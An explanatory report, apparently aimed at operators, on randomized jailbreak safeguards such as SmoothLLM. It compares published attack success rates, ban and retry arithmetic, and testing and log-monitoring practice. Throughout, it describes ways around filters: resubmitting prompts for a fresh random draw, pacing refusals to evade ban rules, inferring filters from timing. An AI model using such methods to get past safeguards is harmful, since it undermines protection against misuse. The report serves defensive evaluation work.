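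The ratio of the noise to the attacker's step size matters more than the amount of noise. For attacks that estimate the best direction from pairs of queries, Qin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of queries needed. It is proportional to (*r* + 0.71)², where *r* is that ratio. Noise equal to the step size raises the limit to about 6 times its noise-free value, and noise twice as large raises it to about 15 times. An attacker can offset the noise by taking larger steps, but only up to a point, because large steps give a poor estimate of the best direction. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased one attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

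Qin and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the noise and adjusted to it, both by tuning the step size and by averaging repeated queries. Each attack had a maximum of 10,000 queries. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images:

| Attack | Average queries per successful attack, without noise | With noise | Attacks that failed, without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
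| NES | 466 | 843 | 1% | 5% |
| Square | 137 | 762 | 2% | 12% |
| SignHunter | 168 | 977 | 3% | 23% |
| Bandit | 210 | 273 | 3% | 48% |
| ECO | 458 | 913 | 0% | 69% |

The noise also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%.

The query averages leave out failed attacks, so they can understate how well the noise works. With noise, Bandit's average rises by only 30%, but nearly half of its attacks fail. If each failure used all 10,000 queries, the attacker used about 520 queries per success without noise and about 9,400 with it, an 18-fold increase.

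Whether the attacker adapts can matter more than either number. In another of Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with the step size fixed at 0.001, NES failed 48% of the time. Averaging ten repeats of each query, with ten times the query budget, reduced the failure rate to 34%. But in the table above, where the attacker could also tune the step size, NES failed 5% of the time. The two tests may have used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a poorly tuned attack can make a noise defence look far stronger than it is.

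Averaging repeated queries can help an attacker even without a larger query budget. With the limit kept at 10,000 queries, averaging ten repeats of each query lowered the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%. On ImageNet, the same change slightly raised the failure rate of NES because the repeats left fewer queries for the search.

Noise worked best when added to another defence. A classifier trained on adversarial examples (images altered to fool it) resisted 50% of Square attacks, and adding noise raised this to 73%. An operator could likewise use noise to supplement a safeguard that is already strong.

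Most of these attackers could see the classifier's scores, while a jailbreaker usually sees only an answer or a refusal. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise inside the network instead of to the image. They report that this also helps against attackers who see only the final label, with little loss of accuracy.

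### Resubmitting the same input

Lucas and colleagues tested an attacker who sends the same image again without doing any search. The defence was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. They compared this defence with a version that used the same noise patterns every time.

To simulate retries, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into groups, each representing one query. With fixed noise, accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker tried. With fresh noise, the share of images that the classifier got right every time kept falling and ended below the accuracy with fixed noise. This happened for every group size they tested, including the usual 100 copies. Larger groups give steadier answers, so retrying helps the attacker less.

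They present the results as curves and give no figures for a particular number of retries. Their claim that the randomized version is always more vulnerable is true only on average. For a given image, the fixed noise may produce the wrong answer, and it then does so every time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their attackers start from different positions. Qin and colleagues' attacker has no working input, and the noise makes one harder to find. Lucas and colleagues' attacker already has an input that works some of the time, so each resubmission, with fresh noise, is another chance for it to work. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against attackers who search by sending queries. The same attacker could search slowly for a promising input and then resubmit it until it works.

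To test whether randomness helps against an attacker who can see inside the classifier, Lucas and colleagues also attacked random and fixed versions of three defences. The two versions of randomized smoothing were about equally robust once each used at least five noisy copies of the input. Results were nearly identical for the two versions of a defence that cleans up the image with an energy-based model.

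The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. The random version classified 88% of attacked images correctly and the fixed version 67%. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the protection survived without randomness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is still substantial. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the figure to 83%, and three patterns matched the fully random version. A small pool of configurations may therefore be enough, although this was a standard attack that did not try to learn the order of the patterns.

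Lucas and colleagues also object that randomness makes a defence hard to evaluate. When an attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or the noise has disrupted the attack. To show how misleading a failed attack can be, they tested k-Winners-Take-All, a non-random defence that also disrupts the signals attacks follow. A single run of a standard attack found only 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a brute-force search over a grid of small changes found 95%. The grid search relies on each altered image always getting the same answer. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defence also test a fixed version of it.

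### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*. The defence makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a checker labels each answer as harmful or not. If it labels more than half harmful, the user gets one of those answers. Otherwise, the user gets one of the answers labelled not harmful.

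SmoothLLM is based on a weakness in GCG, an attack that adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in the string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. They report that SmoothLLM greatly reduces the success of GCG and three other attacks, and that it resists versions of GCG adapted to the defence.

The vote changes how much an attacker gains by retrying. If each altered copy has a probability *h* of producing a harmful answer, then with five copies the bypass rate is

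10*h*³(1 − *h*)² + 5*h*⁴(1 − *h*) + *h*⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the answers are harmful. The same reasoning gives the figures for 11 copies:

| Chance that one copy produces a harmful answer | Bypass rate with 5 copies | Bypass rate with 11 copies | Chance of a success in 20 tries with 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 99.7% |
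| 60% | 68% | 75% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps a lot in the first row, where an attacker facing a single altered copy and no vote would have a 99% chance of success within 20 tries. In the last row, voting hurts the operator, because a prompt that survives most alterations gets through even more reliably with a vote than without one.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee applies only to attacks that fail whenever at least a certain number of characters in the added string change. This assumption suits GCG, but a jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a role-playing story, still makes sense with a few typing errors. The vote also makes the safeguard's responses more consistent, which could help an attacker who is searching for a prompt that works. Qin and colleagues make this objection to voting in image classifiers.

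### SmoothLLM in later evaluations

In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared SmoothLLM with other safeguards on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They set SmoothLLM to change 10% of the characters. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

Six of the nine attacks used prompts prepared in advance, so the attacker couldn't react to SmoothLLM. The other three revised their prompts during the attack. The success rates of these three therefore measure how often an attacker succeeds after many tries, up to 200 queries for LLM-Fuzzer.

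| Attack | Does it adapt to the safeguard? | Success with no safeguard | Success with SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | 13% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | No | 2% | 3% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | No | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| DrAttack | No | 10% | 15% |
| Requests in Bengali | No | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| ActorAttack, over several messages | No | 22.7% | 89.3% |
| TAP | Yes | 13% | 14% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Yes | 49% | 50% |
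| X-Teaming, over several messages | Yes | 91% | 85% |

SmoothLLM clearly helped only against GCG, the attack that inspired it. It barely changed the average success rate of the three adaptive attacks, which was 51% without it and 50% with it. Wang and colleagues tested each of these three attacks on 100 harmful requests, so even the 6-point improvement against X-Teaming could easily be due to chance.

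On average, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no safeguard, the worst result of any safeguard Wang and colleagues tested. But this ranking depends entirely on ActorAttack, whose reported success rate against SmoothLLM looks doubtful. That rate, 89.3%, is exactly the share of ActorAttack attempts that got past SmoothLLM, which would mean that every attempt that got past it produced an answer with the highest harm score. When Llama Guard screened the same prompts, 96.7% got past it but only 22% succeeded. Wang and colleagues may have counted every attempt that got past SmoothLLM as a success. Without ActorAttack, the average is 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no safeguard, so SmoothLLM looks nearly useless against this mixture of attacks, but not harmful.

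Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 safeguards, including SmoothLLM, on six open models. On Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothLLM increased both response time and energy use by more than 400%, since the model has to answer several copies of each prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81% to 55%, but accuracy on multiple-choice law questions didn't change. This is probably because one altered digit can ruin a mathematics problem, while a legal question remains readable with a few wrong letters.

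The same study found that SmoothLLM had little benefit against harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. It lowered the share of these requests accepted from 15% to 11% on Qwen2, from 31.5% to 28.1% on Phi-3.5, and by less than 2 percentage points on the other four models. It also made some models refuse harmless requests more often. On a set of safe questions containing alarming words, Gemma's rate of outright refusals rose from 6.4% to 15.2%.

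Zhang and colleagues consider SmoothLLM highly effective against attacks like GCG, so they still recommend it for operators who face skilled attackers and have the resources to run it. Their experiments included no jailbreaks, so they did not test this advice. Wang and colleagues' results support it for GCG but not for the adaptive attacks that a skilled attacker would be more likely to use.

### Rewriting the prompt

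Some newer safeguards rewrite the whole prompt instead of changing its characters, which should preserve more of an honest user's meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which combines the model's answers to several rewritten versions of the prompt and learns which kind of rewriting to use. The paper reports that SemanticSmooth gave the best balance between safety and usefulness in tests on three models and three attacks. Wang and colleagues also describe JailGuard (2025), which paraphrases or translates the prompt and looks for large differences among the answers, but they included neither safeguard in their comparison.

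Rewriting can also make a harmful request easier to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard that paraphrases the prompt, and it did worse than no safeguard on five of the six models. Llama accepted 7.5% of harmful requests without the safeguard and 31.5% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often keeps the harmful intent. This is a good reason to test SemanticSmooth's rewriting step by itself, though it doesn't show that SemanticSmooth fails, since that method combines several answers.

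### Retrying against a language model

An attacker who makes more attempts is also more likely to break a language model. Figures in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of safeguards, imply that for each of the 12 harmful questions tested, at least one but not all of an automated attack's ten prompts succeeded.

That result doesn't measure how much retrying helps against a randomized safeguard. The 2026 survey lists SmoothLLM as a costly defence but doesn't test it, and none of the five safeguards it tests relies on random draws. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacks include many tries, but the results don't show how much the attacker gained from better prompts and how much from fresh random draws. A tester could separate the two by resubmitting identical prompts to SmoothLLM and to a version with fixed alterations, as Lucas and colleagues did with images.

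None of these studies measures how quickly an attacker learns a mix of safeguard configurations. Qin and colleagues come closest. Their attackers average out the noise to learn how the classifier responds to an image, but they don't learn how often each of several filters is in force. These experiments therefore can't support an operator's claim that attackers will need thousands of queries to learn the mix.

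Tests of SmoothLLM with its random choices fixed should also include prompts that differ only trivially. Adding a single space could still change which characters the safeguard alters, and so give the attacker something close to a new random draw.

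## Choosing and testing a randomized safeguard

The published tests don't show how long a randomly drawn safeguard will withstand an attacker who keeps trying, so operators have to work this out for their own services.

### Stating the harm

An operator doesn't need a randomized safeguard if the model can't help with the harm even without safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the argument that a model lacks this ability an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

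If the model could help an attacker, the operator should write down what the safeguard must prevent, which attackers it must stop and what the operator assumes about them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes this the first step in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. For a randomized safeguard, the operator should also write down whether one harmful answer does most of the damage or the attacker needs many. At a bypass rate of 10%, an attacker needs about 10 tries to get one harmful answer and about 200 to get 20, so the operator has more time to notice an attacker who needs many.

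OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so a single biology answer getting past one layer of defence is less worrying. An auditor should ask for evidence, because this hypothesis justifies accepting a bypass rate that would be far too high if one answer were enough.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease of use. This makes sense only when a person does the retrying, because a program can resend a prompt 100 times with no extra human effort. An operator who randomizes a safeguard therefore shouldn't rate a jailbreak as mild just because it needs retries.

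### What each reply reveals

Suppose an operator runs four filters and names the one that fired in each refusal. A query then has five possible outcomes instead of two. If the configuration doesn't change between queries, the minimum number of queries needed to identify one of 100 configurations falls from seven to three.

Even if all refusals use the same wording, their timing can reveal which filter produced them. A filter that reads the prompt can refuse immediately, while one that reads the answer has to wait for the model to write it. The operator can delay the fast refusals to match the slow ones. Random delays protect less, because an attacker can average them out over repeated queries.

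Some replies help honest users as well as attackers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, and it sends errors and a warning email to customers whose requests repeatedly look dangerous. Anthropic tells users of its Fable 5 model when a filter has blocked a request and passes the request to a weaker model.

| What the user sees | What an attacker learns | What hiding it costs honest users |
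|---|---|---|
| The name of the filter that fired | Which component to work on | They have less idea how to rephrase |
| A notice that a weaker model answered | That a filter blocked the request | They may rely on a worse answer without knowing |
| A pause before the answer begins | That extra checks may be running | Everyone waits, if the operator delays all answers |
| A warning about the account | That a ban may be close | They lose the chance to fix the problem |

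Operators should usually hide which filter blocked a request but still tell the user that one did. An attacker who knows what a good answer looks like would often notice a weaker model anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that reveals less to attackers. A filter that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate filter instead of refusing them. The user doesn't see the first filter's result, but can infer it if the second check causes a noticeable delay.

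### Controlling who gets a new draw

The operator can use the earlier comparison of schedules to choose the redraw unit. Whichever unit they choose, an attacker shouldn't be able to get a new draw by starting a new session or adding a space to the prompt. One way to prevent this is to calculate the configuration only from a secret key, the user's verified identity and the current week.

OpenAI recommends that developers attach a stable code to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole application. An operator could use the same kind of code to keep each user's random draw the same across requests. OpenAI's codes don't carry over between its interfaces, so a developer has to send the code to each one separately. If an operator's draws depended on such codes and one interface didn't receive them, a user could get a new draw by switching to that interface.

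### What bans add to the attacker's costs

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect successful ones quickly. Banning accounts can help, and its effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the operator redraws for every query, a method has a bypass rate of *p*, and each failed query brings a ban with probability *h*. A query succeeds with probability *p*. It fails and brings a ban with probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Otherwise the attacker can try again from the same position. The chance of a success before a ban is therefore

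*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*), or *p* / (*p* + *h* − *ph*).

With a bypass rate of 10%, this gives:

| Chance that a failed query brings a ban | Success before a ban, one account | Success with ten accounts | Average bans per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 69% | over 99.9% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 36% | 99% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 18% | 87% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 9 |

Even if every failure leads to a ban, an attacker with ten accounts will probably succeed at least once. Bans work much better when the attacker needs many answers. To get 20 answers, the attacker loses 9 accounts on average if 5% of failures lead to a ban, and 90 if half of them do.

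Quick bans also make it matter less whether the defender redraws the configuration for each account or for each query. In the earlier game where one configuration in ten has a gap, an attacker has a 10% chance of success per account if each account keeps one configuration. Redrawing for every query raises this chance to 69% when 5% of failures lead to a ban, but only to 18% when half do.

An operator can't ban everyone who triggers a refusal. Suppose the filters wrongly refuse one in 1,000 queries from honest users, and half of all refusals lead to a ban. An honest user who sends 1,000 queries a year then has a 39% chance of losing their account that year.

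A ban after three refusals in one day works much better. Someone who sends 20 honest queries a day for 50 days has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful ban, while an attacker who keeps trying has a 27% chance of succeeding before the third refusal. In practice, wrongful refusals come in clusters, because a biologist or security researcher may trigger several in an hour. An attacker who knows the rule can also stop after two refusals each day and have a 90% chance of success within 11 days.

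A warning can help an attacker in the same way. OpenAI usually cuts off a customer's access to the model if dangerous requests continue for seven days after the problem starts, so an attacker who receives a warning may have time to move to another account.

The operator can also make the safeguard stricter instead of closing the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusing a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, but doesn't give the size of the effect. If, for example, the bypass rate starts at 10% and halves after every refusal, an attacker with one account has only a 19% chance of ever succeeding, even without a ban.

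All these measures depend on recognizing that several accounts belong to one attacker. UK AISI reports that one automated attack was hard to stop in individual conversations but triggered many flags while it searched for a working prompt. It recommends monitoring queries in batches. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes making it hard for anyone who wants biology help to get a second account, and charging perhaps five times as much for that help. A higher price burdens attackers more than honest users, because attackers also pay for their failed attempts.

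### Turning costs into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate risk while accounting for the time attackers lose to bans. The operator hires skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester gets in a given time. Because real bans would interrupt the testers too often, the operator just tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it takes to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the operator's identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

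Suppose each try takes six minutes, a new account takes four hours to set up, and 10% of tries bypass the safeguard. On average, an attacker then spends one hour on tries for each answer, plus the time needed to replace banned accounts. If 5% of failed tries lead to a ban, each answer takes 2.8 hours in total. If half of them do, each answer takes 19 hours.

Suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day, so it would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If the attacker works eight hours a day, getting past the safeguard adds 21 days in the first case and about 142 in the second. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same chance of completing the project after 41 or 162 days with the safeguard as after 20 days with the unprotected model. They combine this assumption with experts' estimates of how many people would persist for that long.

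The result depends heavily on those estimates, and Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. In those cases, an attacker may finish before the operator can respond.

If each account has its own configuration, the operator should give the tester a newly drawn configuration after each simulated ban. Otherwise, a tester who keeps the same account also keeps the same configuration, and the test may miss the advantage a real attacker gets from switching accounts and receiving a new one.

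### Changing the pool

Redrawing from the same pool doesn't undo what attackers have learned about the pool. An attacker with a working method for each of the 20 committees of judge models can try the same methods after every redraw.

Adding a configuration may not help much either. If 8 of the 20 committees miss a method, adding one that catches it lowers the bypass rate only from 40% to 38%. Removing the eight that miss it lowers the rate to zero, but the other 12 may share a weakness to some other method, so the operator has to retest every known method before making the change. OpenAI similarly checks for Astra that its safeguards still cover the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

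How often an operator needs to update the pool depends on how quickly attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied ten months of real conversations and found that detectors trained only once eventually failed. Retraining one detector every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. These are averages over many prompts, so they don't measure how often a single prompt would get through on repeated tries. But they suggest that regular retraining can keep up with much of the change in attacks.

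Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator that updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks and allows itself a month to bring rising risk back under control. In their simulation, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be too long for a harm that takes only days.

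An update can also make the service worse for honest users. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. By contrast, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that made Anthropic's biology filter block far fewer harmless requests.

The operator should set a limit on the bypass rate in advance and change the pool of configurations when any attack method exceeds it. If a method bypasses every configuration, the operator needs a new defence immediately.

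### How many trials a test needs

The usual measures of a safeguard don't account for retries. Wang and colleagues' *SoK* on jailbreak guardrails, for example, measures the share of attack queries that succeed, the share that get past the safeguard, the share of harmless queries it blocks, and the added delay. An operator also needs to know the chance that at least one of a given number of tries will succeed.

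OpenAI reports a test of Astra that counts the model as successful, for a budget of *n* attempts, only if all *n* fail to get harmful help. The attackers can read the model's replies and change their approach. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses in its public service, so the results cover only one layer of the defence.

If *n* independent bypass attempts all fail, the bypass rate may still be above zero. The operator can be 95% confident that it is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of *n* failures in a row is about 5%.

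To support a claim about retries, the operator needs many more trials than the attacker has tries:

| Attacker's tries | Clean trials to show under 10% chance of success | Clean trials to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 285 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 2,800 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 28,000 | about 300,000 |

If an attack succeeds once during testing, the operator would need about 47,000 trials in total to show that the chance of a success within 100 tries is under 1%. These numbers cover only one method and one harmful request. To show the same for each of 50 methods, an operator would need a total of 1.5 million trials without a successful attack.

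Limiting the attacker's tries makes the claim easier to test. Suppose bans stop each account after three tries and an attacker can get ten accounts. The operator then needs about 9,000 tries without a success to show that the chance of success within 30 tries is under 1%. Testers could instead run 300 complete attacks of up to 30 tries each. That takes the same number of tries, but it also tests the bans and doesn't require assuming that the tries within an attack are independent.

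If the operator redraws the configuration for every query, it only needs to measure each method's average bypass rate over the mix. When a configuration stays in force across queries, the operator needs a separate rate for each configuration. If a method fails in all 30 trials against each of 20 configurations, the 600 trials together indicate an average bypass rate of at most about 0.5%, but the rate for any single configuration could still be almost 10%.

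Testers should choose the configuration themselves instead of waiting for random draws. If one of 20 configurations always lets a method through, trying each one once will find the gap in at most 20 trials. With random draws, testers need 59 trials for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can make a randomized safeguard look stronger than it is:

- Averaging over all the methods. An attacker will concentrate on the ones that work best.
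- Keeping the pool secret from the testers. Clymer and colleagues give their testers at least as much information as real attackers would have.
- Using an attack program that gives up after one refusal.
- Counting 100 draws for each of 300 prompts as 30,000 trials of every prompt. Each prompt has had only 100, which limits its bypass rate to about 3%.
- Trying several mixes, choosing the one with the best result and reporting that same result. The winner may have been lucky, so it needs a new test.

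### Signs of erosion in the logs

The operator should record which configuration handled each query. Without that record, nobody can tell whether attackers succeed more often against some configurations than others.

| Pattern in the logs | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users resend refused prompts almost unchanged | They are hoping for an easier draw | Honest users have found that asking again works |
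| Users leave after a refusal and start new sessions | They are looking for a weak configuration | People often start again when a conversation goes badly |
| New accounts send prompts like those of banned users | Banned users have returned | Several people are using the same template |
| Risky requests rise when one configuration is in force | Someone has found a gap and shared it | A news story has made the subject popular |
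| Refusals fall although the pool hasn't changed | A new method beats most of the pool | Fewer people are asking for harmful content |

Honest retries are a particular problem for randomized safeguards because they look like an attacker's retries. When the safeguard makes a new random draw for every query, users who are wrongly refused learn to resend the same question. With a fixed filter, they learn to rephrase, because the filter usually refuses the same question again.

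Refusals also don't show which attacks succeeded. To look for successful attacks, the operator can take a sample of answered queries and run each through every configuration. If the configuration in use allowed a query that 15 of the other 19 would have blocked, someone should read that query. This check will miss any method that gets past every configuration, so the operator still needs outside testers and user reports.

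### When a fixed safeguard is better

Before randomizing, an operator should find the most effective attack on the planned mix and the most effective attack on each fixed configuration. If the best attack on the strongest fixed configuration gets through 4% of the time and the best attack on an even mix gets through 6% of the time, the even mix makes the safeguard worse.

Running several configurations together may be better than choosing among them. In the earlier example where each of five configurations leaves a different method open, any two together block all five. The pair costs more to run, and if each configuration wrongly refuses 1% of honest queries, the pair may refuse up to 2%.

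If a resource-intensive check can cover only a tenth of the queries, the operator should usually use a less intensive filter to choose them. Checking a random tenth would stop at most 10% of attacks. If the filter flags 90% of attacks, the check can stop up to 90%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that improving a fixed safeguard can also help. Human testers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk weaknesses per attempt when one filter judged whole exchanges than when separate filters judged prompts and answers. The improved filter needed more compute, so the paper puts a filter that needs less in front of it. The comparison didn't include a randomized safeguard.

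A strict filter that runs only occasionally can still wrongly refuse many honest users. Zhang and colleagues found that with Self-Defend, which examines a request's intent before the model answers, the Gemma model accepted none of their harmful requests but refused more than half of the safe questions containing alarming words. If an operator used Self-Defend on one query in ten, it would wrongly refuse about 5% of such questions and stop only about a tenth of the harmful requests that would otherwise get through.

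Random checks are more useful for detecting an attacker who needs many answers than one who needs few. If an operator randomly reviews a tenth of all answers after sending them, an attacker who needs 20 harmful answers has about a 12% chance of avoiding every review. If the reviewers recognize the harm and can act before the attacker finishes, the operator can stop the attacker's project even if every filter failed.
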